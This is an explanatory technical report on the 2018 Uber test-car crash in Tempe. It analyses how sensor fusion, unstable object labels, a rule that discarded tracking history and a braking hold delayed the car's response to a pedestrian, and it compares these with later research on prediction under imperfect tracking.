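# The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe: perception errors, system design and how to tell their contributions apart

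## The crash and the parts of the driving system

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with its own sensors, computers and software. ATG was still developing this automated driving system (ADS), so an employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States.

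The car was in the right lane, travelling at about the 45 mph limit, on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg walked east from the median on the car's left, pushing the bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk; the nearest was 380 feet further north. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The ADS tracked her until impact but never labelled her a pedestrian. It did not slow down for her, though it slowed slightly for a right turn it had planned at the next intersection. The operator had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

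The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with ATG's poor safety management among the contributing factors. It estimated that the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg well over 2.1 seconds before impact, so the delay arose somewhere between the sensors and the brakes.

Some of the ADS's behaviour came from learned components, which are parts trained on data. The rest came from design choices that engineers or managers made about rules, thresholds, interfaces and what to leave out. Either can contribute to a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that ends in harm unless something intervenes. In Tempe the hazard was a car closing on a pedestrian at over 40 mph with no plan to brake. Working out how much the learned components and the design choices each contributed requires some idea of how the car turned sensor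 readings into driving.

### From sensors to brakes

Ensar Becic, who led the NTSB's work on the car's automation, described the hardware in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A single lidar on the roof fired laser pulses in every direction and timed their return to measure distance. Its range was over 100 metres, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers 100 metres in about five seconds. Eight radars, two at the front, two on each side and two at the rear, measured distance with radio waves. Each alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65 metres.

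Radar also measures how fast an object is moving relative to the car, according to Uber ATG's *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019). The crash car's lidar measured positions, so the software had to compare an object's positions over time to calculate its speed and direction.

The car also had eleven cameras. (Becic's text gives ten, but the cameras it lists add up to eleven, the figure in the final report.) Four of these covered the area right around the car and were not in use that night. Twelve ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 metres were also not in use, but they could hardly have helped, since at 45 mph the car covered 5 metres in a quarter of a second. The sensors had a scheduled recalibration five days before the crash, and the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

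Twelve days before the crash, Matt Ranney (2018), an ATG engineer who worked on simulation, described the software as a chain of stages in his talk *Inside a Self-Driving Uber*. He gave the talk again at a machine-learning conference, and in the recorded version he went through the stages one at a time.

The driving system started from a map of each route. To make it, ATG staff drove the route manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs and buildings, and people then checked that the map had the traffic laws right. On the road, the software matched live lidar readings to the map to locate the car to within a few centimetres. The ADS would not engage off the mapped routes. The operator was responsible for observing other limits, such as no testing in heavy rain. The limits allowed driving at night and at 45 mph. ATG's fleet had already driven the crash route about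 50,000 times.

The next part is perception, which finds the objects around the car. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead in the adjacent lane. In detection, the software combines laser, radar and camera data into one object with a position. It then labels the object. The crash car had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other", which covered anything unknown. In tracking, the software has to keep matching the object it detects now to the one it detected before. The object's stored past positions are its tracking history. When the three kinds of sensor disagreed, a priority scheme favoured some over others and gave weight to the most recent observation.

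Prediction then estimates where the object will be over the next several seconds. The crash car's software based this estimate on the object's tracking history and on a goal, an assumed destination or direction that depended on the object's label and its place on the map. It would normally assign a cyclist in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software generated several possible paths from the goal and the history and kept updating them.

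The planning stage uses the route, the traffic rules and the predicted paths to choose the car's course and speed. In Ranney's example, the plan reached about ten seconds ahead. The planner has to slow or steer the car if the cyclist's predicted path crosses the car's own, but it need not change the plan if the cyclist is predicted to stay in the next lane. ATG's planner was designed to make changes smoothly and had a separate emergency procedure, which included holding off braking for one second. Controls, the last stage, turn the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

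Ranney's account of testing shows that this chain divides cleanly. In one kind of simulation, his team replaced the sensors and all of perception with a video-game engine, which generated objects and fed them directly to prediction. The rest of the software ran as usual. The later stages therefore work on a list of objects with labels and positions, whatever the source of the list. In such a system, a wrong label passes down the chain and affects every later stage. The division also makes it possible, at least in principle, to ask what the later stages would have done with a better list.

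### What the investigators had to go on

Almost everything on the public record about the software's behaviour that night comes from ATG. The company gave the NTSB a dataset with the time of detection, the labels, the predicted paths and the car's planned and actual movements. At the investigators' request, it added a playback of the sensor information, which they used to build their timeline. ATG's chief of staff, Noah Zych, and a Volvo adviser, Jan Ivarsson, were members of the group that Becic chaired.

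The NTSB could check part of this independently. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and where these overlapped with ATG's figures for the car's motion, the two agreed. But the Volvo modules held nothing about which objects ATG's software had found or how it had labelled them, so that information comes only from ATG. The one Volvo module that logs the factory safety systems was empty, because those systems were off while the ADS drove. ATG acknowledges in its guide for emergency crews that most data from its cars is "useful only when processed through proprietary systems". Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the logs were wrong, and they reflect badly on ATG, which is some reason to trust them.

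The timeline also records only changes of label and predicted path, and the NTSB cautioned that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those listed. Some figures changed during the investigation. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a database summary of the agency's early findings, puts the first detection about 6 seconds before impact, with the car at 43 mph, and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final figures are 5.6 seconds, 44 mph and 1.2 seconds. The differences are small, but the final report should take precedence.

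IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* is a good short account, and it names the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, which the NTSB does not. It also reports that the car alerted the operator when the hold on braking began, but the NTSB found that no alert came at that point.

### Which parts were learned

Neither NTSB document separates the software into learned and hand-written parts. Becic described what each function did without mentioning machine learning. The final report's analysis of ATG's risk management mentions machine learning as one reason to expect errors in any system under development, but does not tie it to a component. Information about which parts were learned therefore has to come from ATG's engineers, who were describing their software in general and not this crash.

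Ranney is the best source on the parts of the driving system. He called perception "mostly learned models", which were trained on recordings of real drives in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. He described prediction as a mix of hand-coded algorithms and learned models, "not a pure machine learning solution by any means". ATG enforced speed limits and turn restrictions in planning, and he mentioned no learning there. He was talking about the fleet, but his description should fit the crash car reasonably well, since the NTSB noted that all of ATG's 2017 XC90s ran the same system at the time.

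Ranney also gave an example of fixing a learned component. In Pittsburgh, a test car planned to pass too close to somebody getting out of a parked vehicle, and the safety driver took over. The software had detected the person but not the open door. ATG labelled more data, retrained the model and replayed the same recordings through the new version, which left enough room. By his account, nobody wrote a rule about doors. By contrast, a one-second hold on braking is a rule that an engineer can find and delete.

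Later ATG publications are weaker evidence. Uber (2020), an engineering post on the company's machine-learning tools published two years after the crash, described perception models that output a probability for each type of object. By then, prediction and planning used trained models as well. If a model outputs probabilities, something else has to choose one label from them. If the 2018 car worked this way, the method of choosing was a design choice within a learned stage. The priority scheme among the sensors was probably another, as was the list of four labels. "The classifier" is thus shorthand for trained models plus some rules around them, which the NTSB mentions but does not describe in detail.

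ATG published its safety report on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. The software-safety specialist Philip Koopman reviewed it in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) and found nothing that looked like a formal safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case would have been the natural place to set out which hazards each part could cause. Koopman noted that ATG said it was working on one.

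One passage in the NTSB's final report could undermine the whole division. According to that passage, the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". Read literally, this means a rule caused the missing label, and IEEE Spectrum read it that way, reporting that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. If so, the learned component had little to do with the missing label.

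The literal reading is probably wrong. Elsewhere the NTSB explains that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing midblock. It adds that the software might still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it consistently labelled them a "pedestrian". That condition would be pointless if the label were unavailable away from crosswalks. The analysis chapter also attributes the missing label to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it calls "a challenging task for any ADS". It seems more likely that the sentence combines a labelling failure with a prediction failure, and that the crosswalk rule explains only the prediction failure.

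The working assumption is that the object classifier was learned, and that the rules on tracking history, goals and braking were design choices. The evidence for a design choice is strongest for the hold on braking, because ATG told the NTSB that it added the hold out of concern about false alarms. The evidence is also good for the other two rules, which the NTSB describes as features of the system's design. The software dropped an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock.

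The assumption is most open to doubt for prediction. Ranney's remarks imply that prediction used some learned models. Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2020) also reported in *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* that ATG had put a deep-learning predictor into its fleet after successful tests, though their abstract does not date the deployment. Even if such a model was running in Tempe, the rule on history would have applied before it made a prediction. According to the NTSB's description, the system did not use Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path after a change of label.

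## What the sensors and the classifier reported

Without the predicted paths, the NTSB's timeline runs as follows, up to the moment when the software recognised an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Vehicle and other, alternating several times |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
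| 1.5 | Lidar | Other |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

Each label held until the next entry, so the longest the classifier kept one label before the emergency was 1.1 seconds, for "bicycle". Radar probably detected Herzberg first because it had a longer range than the lidar, and at 107 metres she was near the limit of the lidar's range. The car had travelled another 8 metres by the first lidar entry, so the lidar seems to have detected her roughly as she came into range.

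The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which the agency issued in 2018, gives a different sequence. It has radar and lidar registering Herzberg together, and the labels running from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. The two versions fit together if the earlier one counts only the lidar labels, since the first of those was "other". The same confusion appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, where the timeline starts with radar's "vehicle" but a later paragraph gives "other" as the initial label. More importantly, the preliminary sequence leaves out the return to "other" at 1.5 seconds. Without it, the software seems to have been closing in on an answer. The final timeline shows that the label was still changing when the emergency began. (The threshold for emergency braking also differs: 6.5 m/s² in the preliminary report and 7 m/s² in the final one.)

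### How the system combined its sensors

Software in a car with three kinds of sensor needs a way to settle disagreements among them. It can merge the measurements and then label the result, or identify objects from each sensor separately and use rules to decide which to follow. ATG's software fused data from all three and also applied its priority scheme, but the NTSB did not publish how the scheme ranked the sensors or how much weight it gave to recent detections.

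The timeline attributes the first label to radar and every later one to lidar, which suggests that the software gave lidar priority as soon as lidar detected an object. Radar had already estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but at 5.2 seconds the software treated the lidar detection as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. The first change of label therefore looks like a switch between sensors, and the trained classifier may have had little to do with it.

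The cameras' contribution is the hardest part to reconstruct. ATG used the forward camera mainly to detect vehicles and pedestrians and to read traffic lights, so it might have supplied the missing label, but the timeline lists no detection or classification by a camera. According to one passage in the NTSB's analysis, lidar, radar and camera all detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact. The timeline attributes that detection to radar alone, and it is more reliable because investigators compiled it directly from the sensor output. The camera's recording also supports the timeline, since Herzberg becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact.

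Darkness would be the obvious reason if the cameras contributed little until the last 2 seconds, but the fleet-monitoring video may exaggerate how dark it was. The preliminary report said that the street lights did not directly illuminate the place where the pedestrian crossed. The final report says that they gave enough light for an attentive operator to see her. Investigators who visited at the same hour found visibility much better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the crash car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, when the car was still 637 feet from the impact site. The software may also have extracted more from the raw images than a viewer can see in the video. Still, if the cameras did contribute little until the last 2 seconds, the earlier labels were based on lidar and radar, which record shape, distance and motion but not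 what a person looks like.

### Detection, location, label and stability

Perception can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so it helps to examine each part of its output separately. The system detected the pedestrian with more than twice the time the car needed to stop. The NTSB thought even an attentive driver might have missed her at that moment, because the car was still finishing a curve, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane.

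The system also seems to have located Herzberg correctly. The NTSB reports no location error, and the positions fit a person walking at a steady pace. She had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and at 1.5 seconds the software placed her partly in the car's own lane. The left through lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she crossed it in about 2.4 seconds at just under 4 mph, a brisk walk. This check is rough because the NTSB took her positions from the ADS data, but a large error would be hard to reconcile with where the car hit her.

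The system never applied the correct label, "pedestrian", although it was one of the four available. Its clearest mistake was "vehicle", a label that came first from radar and then, on and off, from lidar until 2.7 seconds before impact.

The label was also unstable, changing five times outside the alternating stretch and several more times within it. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said in November 2019 that the system "waffled" between the labels (TTNews, 2019). An unstable label is a separate fault from a wrong one. If the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle throughout, the label would still have been wrong, but the software would have kept her tracking history, which it discarded at each change.

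### "Bicycle" and "other"

"Bicycle" is less clearly wrong than "vehicle", since there was a bicycle. Instructions for labelling training data mostly agree that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, though they differ on how to label the bicycle. According to Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, the widely used rule is that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, which covers a person pushing a bicycle. The driving dataset *InfraParis* (2023) also puts people pushing bicycles in its "person" class. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a set of street images from Gothenburg, labels such a person as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. All three were published after the crash, so they don't show what instructions ATG gave its own annotators.

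By these conventions, "bicycle" was half right if it referred only to the bicycle and wrong if it referred to the person and bicycle together. ATG seems to have used the label in the second sense. The NTSB's description of the software lists the class as "bicyclists", and the software could give an object with this label the goal of travelling along its lane, as a rider would. Herzberg was walking across the lane, so the label was wrong for the purpose of driving.

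The classifier's mistake was understandable. Herzberg had the bicycle on her left as she walked east, and the car came from the south, so her body was between the car and the bicycle. From the side, a person walking a bicycle is about as long as a cyclist. Schwirten and colleagues' examples of ambiguous cases include an image of a rider who could pass for a pedestrian pushing a bike. People also find small or distant objects harder to label. Rasch and Pai had three annotators independently label the same 258 images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.96 for large objects and 0.78 for small ones.

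Part of the difficulty was that the software had to give one label to a combination of person and bicycle, and none of the four labels described it. Labelling the two separately, as Rasch and Pai do, avoids having to choose one label. ATG's list was conventional, however. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) describes early lidar research that sorted tracked objects into car, cyclist, pedestrian or other.

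*Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from ATG (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2019), makes a good case for having a label like "other". It gives the example of a driver who changes lanes to avoid a small black creature without knowing what it is, and argues that a car's software should likewise be able to locate an object without knowing its category. The paper's neural network scores each lidar point against learned profiles of known objects and against a "none of these" option. Points that score highest on "none of these" count as unknown, and the software groups them into objects. On a large set of North American driving data, the network scored 66 out of 100 for unknown objects and 81.5 for known ones such as vehicles and pedestrians, on closely related measures.

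"Unknown" is the correct label for a raccoon, because the classifier's known classes do not include raccoons. They do include pedestrians, so labeling Herzberg "other" was an error. It was a milder error than "vehicle", because it gave the later stages no false information about what she was. The danger of having no information depends on how those stages treat an unidentified object in the road, which ATG's engineers had set by rule. Having such a label did not put ATG behind the rest of the field, since *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) reported that most models for dividing lidar scans into objects still assumed a fixed list of classes and failed to detect anything outside it.

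### Gaps in the record

The NTSB published the labels that the software chose but not the confidence scores, which would help show where the fault lay. If the classifier had rated "bicycle" at 50% and "pedestrian" at 45%, a more cautious rule for choosing between them could have treated Herzberg as a possible pedestrian. If it had rated "pedestrian" at 1%, no sensible rule would have done so, and the fault would lie in the trained model or its data.

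The agency also gave no count of the label changes between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, saying only that the label changed "several times", but the timeline allows an upper limit. A motion plan made at 1.5 seconds stayed valid for "the next two data points" and had failed by 1.2 seconds, which implies one data point every tenth of a second. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018), an ATG paper from six months after the crash, gives the same interval as its example for a tracker. The stretch from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds would then contain twelve data points. Because the label sometimes stayed the same from one point to the next, it would have changed at most eleven times in that stretch, and at most sixteen times including the five changes outside it.

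Nobody has published the cause of the switching. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a test of lidar sensors mounted on street infrastructure, describes one possible mechanism. Its classifier went through several labels for the same road user as its estimate of the object's size grew. The label each object had for most of its track was correct in 47 of 48 cases. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, whom the classifier labelled a pedestrian. The paper suggests giving the software more memory so that it would favour the label that had been most probable over the whole track.

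Herzberg's label may have been unstable because a lidar gets few returns from a person 100 metres away and more as the car approaches. The priority the system gave to recent detections may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. Giving more weight to earlier detections would probably have steadied the label without correcting it, because the system never classified her as a pedestrian. That weighting is a rule added on top of the classifier, so the trained model may not be the only cause of an unstable label.

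The NTSB did not report whether ATG's training recordings included people pushing bicycles at night, or how annotators had labelled them. Such choices measurably affect a detector's errors. Schwirten and colleagues retrained a pedestrian detector after removing the examples on which annotators would most often disagree about whether the object was a person. It then raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real people, especially those partly hidden from view. A developer troubled by false alarms, as ATG was, might well accept more missed people in exchange, but there is no public evidence on whether ATG pruned its data in this way.

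## How a new label erased the pedestrian's movement

The prediction stage of ATG's software gave each object a goal based on its label. When the label changed, the software disregarded the object's past positions, which are the main evidence that a pedestrian is crossing a road.

The NTSB describes the prediction rules in prose. Put in order, they make a short procedure, which the software repeated for each object as new sensor data came in:

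1. Take the object's current position and label from perception.
2. Compare the label with the previous one. If it has changed, ignore the object's earlier positions.
3. Choose a goal from the label and the place. A vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane normally gets the goal of following that lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk gets no goal, and neither does an object labelled "other".
4. Generate possible paths from the goal and whatever history remains. Treat an "other" object as standing still. A pedestrian without a goal may still get a path across the road, based on observed speed, if the software has kept detecting the person and kept the label "pedestrian".
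5. Compare the paths with the car's own. If one crosses it, change the motion plan or start the emergency procedure. Ignore an "other" object unless it is already in the car's path.

The NTSB explains that the software treated objects labeled "other" this way because it had not identified them and so could not infer where they would generally be heading. That justifies not assigning them a goal, but it is a weak reason to assume they are stationary, because a few seconds of positions show which way an object is moving, whatever it is.

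The goals seem to describe what road users do when they obey the law. Vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes, and pedestrians cross at crosswalks. Arizona law bars pedestrians from crossing between adjacent signalled intersections except at a marked crosswalk, so a list of lawful behavior would not include a midblock crossing.

ATG knew that people jaywalked, at least on roads like this one. Its operator training used motorised dummies on a closed course and covered jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. The median beside the crash site had an X-shaped area of brick paving that looked like a path, although signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The missing goal probably had no direct effect that night, however, because it would have applied only to an object labelled "pedestrian", and the system never gave Herzberg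 that label.

### Where she was on the road

The NTSB published enough measurements to work out Herzberg's walking speed and compare her real movement with the software's predictions. At the crash site the northbound road was 51 feet wide. From right to left, it had a 4-foot bicycle lane, the car's 13.6-foot lane and the 13.6-foot left through lane. Two left-turn lanes were beginning to form in the remaining 51 − 4 − 13.6 − 13.6 = 19.8 feet beside the median. The left through lane therefore started 19.8 feet from the median kerb, and the car's lane 33.4 feet from it.

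Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. She walked 9.8 feet in those 1.7 seconds, at about 5.8 feet per second (3.9 mph). At that speed she needed 2.4 seconds to cross the left through lane and would have reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact. According to the ADS log, she was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds, a figure the calculation did not use.

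The damage to the car provides another check, which does not depend on ATG's data. At a steady 5.8 feet per second, Herzberg would have been about 42 feet from the median at impact. That is 9 feet into the car's lane and about 2 feet to the right of its centre. Investigators found the contact damage concentrated slightly towards the passenger side, which fits if the car was near the middle of its lane. Video from the car shows it hitting her at a nearly perpendicular angle, so it is reasonable to treat her path as a straight line across the road.

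The inputs are rounded, and "just entered" is not a precise position. If she was 9 or 11 feet from the kerb at first detection, her speed comes out at 6.4 or 5.2 feet per second, respectively. Both figures still support the conclusion that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

### What the software predicted

The table below compares the software's predictions with the pedestrian's distance from the median kerb, estimated by assuming she walked at a steady pace. The car's lane began 33.4 feet from that kerb.

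| Seconds before impact | Label and history | Predicted path | Estimated distance from median kerb (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, first detection | None | 10 |
| 5.2 | Other, no history | Standing still | 12 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, no history | Standing still | 18 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, short history | Along the left through lane | 20 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left through lane | 20 to 27 |
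| 2.6 | Bicycle, no history | Standing still | 27 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, short history | Along the left through lane | 28 |
| 1.5 | Other, no history | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | 34 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, no history | Along the car's lane | 35 |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would either stay where she was or travel up the road in the lane beside the car. Neither prediction included the sideways movement needed to bring her into the car's lane, so the software found no conflict until she had reached that lane.

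Radar had estimated a speed at 5.6 seconds, but that estimate could not have helped much. Radar measures speed along the line between the sensor and the object. Herzberg was walking almost at right angles to that line, so only about 0.5 of her 5.8 feet per second would have registered. The software could detect her crossing only from changes in her position over several readings. When lidar took over at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object with no earlier readings.

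When the software relabeled the pedestrian as a "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, it discarded the previous second of her positions. She had walked about 6 feet since the lidar first detected her, but the software had no history for a "vehicle" at that spot and predicted that it would stand still. After the label had held for 0.3 seconds, the software had a little history and a goal, and it predicted that she would drive north in the left through lane. From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact, each change of label returned the prediction to standing still, and whenever the label held, the prediction returned to the left lane.

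The loss of history can't be the whole explanation. The software kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 until 1.5 seconds before impact. During that time, it could have collected about ten new positions, and Herzberg walked more than 6 feet to the right, nearly half the width of the lane. Yet from 2.5 seconds onwards, it still predicted that she would ride up the left lane. The goal assigned to a bicycle apparently outweighed a second of contrary movement. The NTSB says the software generated several possible paths for each object, so it may have considered a crossing path and ranked it lower, but the published timeline lists no such path.

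The timeline also does not fully match the software's rules. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an object in a travel lane that is newly labelled "bicycle" gets the goal of following the lane. The final report uses the weaker wording "could be assigned", which fits the record better. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a newly labelled bicycle would stand still, but at 1.2 seconds it gave one a goal immediately. The NTSB does not explain the difference, though it warns that prediction depended on many other factors. Assigning the goal at 2.6 seconds would not have revealed the danger, because a bicycle predicted to follow the left lane would also have missed the car.

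The label changed to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian reached the car's lane. The software treated "other" objects as stationary, so the planner worked out a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. In the next 0.3 seconds she moved another 1.7 feet that way, and the planned manoeuvre was no longer possible. The software then detected an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left.

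### What a straight line would have shown

A much simpler prediction would have found the conflict earlier. Suppose that at 3.9 seconds the software had assumed that she would keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, and that the car would stay in its lane at its current 44.8 mph. The car was 243 feet from the point of impact, so it would have arrived in 3.7 seconds. By then she would have walked another 21 feet and been about 41 feet from the median, which is 7.7 feet into the car's 13.6-foot-wide lane and within a foot of its centre. Even if her starting position were off by a foot in either direction, she would still have been in the lane when the car arrived.

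Such a prediction would have given the car time to stop gently. Stopping from 44.8 mph within 243 feet takes a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², less than half the 7 m/s² above which ATG's software treated a situation as an emergency.

Assuming a constant speed in a straight line is crude, but Volvo's engineers assumed the same when they later simulated the crash with a range of walking speeds and crossing angles. The more serious objection is that people in the road often stop to let a car pass. A car that braked for everyone walking towards its lane would often brake unnecessarily, and ATG was already worried about false alarms. This objection is strongest for people on the pavement or the median, since most of them will wait at the kerb, and weaker for someone who has already walked 20 feet into the road and entered a travel lane. Gentle braking also does little harm if the person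 does stop.

A straight-line prediction also needs enough history to estimate a speed. Suppose each lidar position could be off by half a foot. Between two positions a tenth of a second apart, the combined error could be a foot, so the estimated speed could be off by 10 feet per second, which is more than Herzberg's walking speed. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had only 0.3 seconds of history under its "vehicle" label, and the error could still be over 3 feet per second. If it had also used the positions it discarded, it would have had 1.3 seconds of history since the first lidar detection, and the error would have been less than 1 foot per second, small enough for a usable estimate.

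### What a broken history costs

ATG's reliance on an unbroken history was common. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, note that nearly all methods for predicting the movement of road users still assume reliable tracking, although most trackers score below 72% on a common measure of how consistently they track each object's identity. They tested what happens when that assumption fails by taking QCNet, a leading prediction model, and removing the information that linked each object's past detections. They used Argoverse 2, a large set of recorded driving scenes.

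QCNet makes six guesses about where an object will go and is scored on the best one. The best guess was on average 1.29 metres from the object's true final position with tracking and 3.23 metres without it. The share of cases in which the best guess was more than 2 metres off rose from 16% to 52%. Another leading model, DeMo, got worse by a similar amount.

Part of that drop came from testing the model on a kind of input that was absent from its training data. When Xu's team retrained part of QCNet with some of the past movements randomly hidden, the error fell back to 1.49 metres and the miss rate to 21%. A predictor can therefore work fairly well with missing history if its developers train it for that. The test was also easier than the Tempe case in one respect, because QCNet still received each object's current speed and direction without tracking, whereas ATG's software could not determine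 Herzberg's velocity when lidar first detected her.

In the same experiment, QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new tracking before it overtook HiMAP, the team's own model, which works without tracking. Vehicles in the dataset travelled 10.7 metres on average in that time. ATG's software never kept one label for that long before the emergency. The comparison is loose, because QCNet is a newer model and the benchmark requires precise positions several seconds ahead, while noticing that someone is walking across the road takes less history. But it suggests that a predictor reset at intervals of a second or less never fully recovers.

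Even an unbroken track can mislead a predictor. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) took pedestrian predictors trained on clean, hand-checked movements and gave them the output of a real tracker on surveillance video from Oxford and the VIRAT collection, as well as simulated detections for a third set of recordings. Retraining the models on histories with realistic tracking errors, with guidance from a model trained on clean data, cut the average error by 29% to 64%, depending on the model and dataset.

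The original models were also overconfident. On the Oxford video, the regions that one model predicted would contain the pedestrian's true position 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time. Retraining raised this to 86%. For a driving system, this may matter more than the average error, since a planner that relies on a narrow prediction will not leave extra room. The study did not cover complete breaks in a track, so it doesn't show how quickly a model recovers from a reset like ATG's.

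Slow processing can also leave gaps in an object's history, because a system that processes ten scans a second has to drop any scan that takes longer than a tenth of a second. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied lidar detection delays in two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. The team altered recorded scans so that the software found more objects in them, which raised the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds. The share of dropped scans rose by 9%, and the predicted paths deviated significantly as a result.

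These figures describe detection and prediction, but simulated drives can also show what happens to the car. In an older study, *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) searched automatically for scenes that exposed weaknesses in Apollo 7.0, a version from 2021. Out of 1,200 short simulations, they found 11 with bad outcomes, including eight collisions. In one collision, which resembles the Tempe crash, Apollo had detected the pedestrian in only 45% of readings over the preceding four seconds. Its detection became steady about half a second before impact, too late for braking to prevent the collision. Because the search targeted failures, these numbers do not show how often such collisions would happen in normal driving. The cause also differed from that in Tempe, where ATG's software had the pedestrian's positions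 but set them aside.

### Keeping the movement when the label changes

The simplest alternative is to keep an object's history when its label changes, as ATG did after the crash. This would not have required a better classifier or a new sensor. The NTSB says that the ADS continued to track Herzberg until impact, and its timeline repeatedly describes an existing object's label changing rather than a new object appearing. The software therefore seems to have tracked her as the same object, at least after the switch from radar to lidar, but the rule prevented it from using her earlier tracking history to predict her path.

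The agency does not say why ATG's engineers wrote the rule. One plausible reason is that a change of label can indicate a tracking mistake. If a person steps out from behind a parked van, a tracker may attach the person's position to the van's track. The label changes because the object has changed, and joining the two sets of positions would produce a false speed. Discarding the history protects against that mistake, but it also discards valid history whenever the tracker is following one object correctly and the classifier changes its label.

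A system can instead check whether the earlier and later positions plausibly belong to one object. At 5.8 feet per second, Herzberg moved about 7 inches between readings, so each new position was close to the one before. *V2X-RECT* (2025), a prediction system for cars that share sensor data with other viewpoints, makes a similar check. It compares tracks of road users from different viewpoints and uses their overlap in space and time to correct mistaken identities before predicting. The test car in Tempe had no second viewpoint, but it had a map and steady readings, and its target was moving at walking pace on an open road, which should make the matching easier.

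Keeping an object's history after its label changed would have solved only part of the problem, given ATG's other rules. The system treated every "other" object as stationary, so a longer history would not have given it a predicted path. The system still predicted that a "bicycle" with a second of history would follow its lane. A prediction system also has to give past positions enough weight to override an assumed goal that they contradict.

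Another approach is to make one prediction that ignores labels, such as the straight-line calculation, which needs only positions and times. It would be a poor replacement for a full predictor because it can't account for a car following a bend or a cyclist slowing for a red light. But it could run alongside one, with the planner responding if either prediction puts an object in the car's path.

Xu and colleagues built HiMAP as a similar fallback, but it does not depend on a straight line. It records the past positions of all detected objects on a map, without linking them into tracks. To predict an object's movement, it works backwards from the current position to find earlier detections that fit. On the Argoverse 2 test, its final error without tracking was 1.33 metres, close to QCNet's 1.29 metres with perfect tracking. HiMAP does use an object's category as an input, and nobody has published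 a test of how it handles a category that keeps changing. But its stored detections would remain available after a change of label, unlike ATG's.

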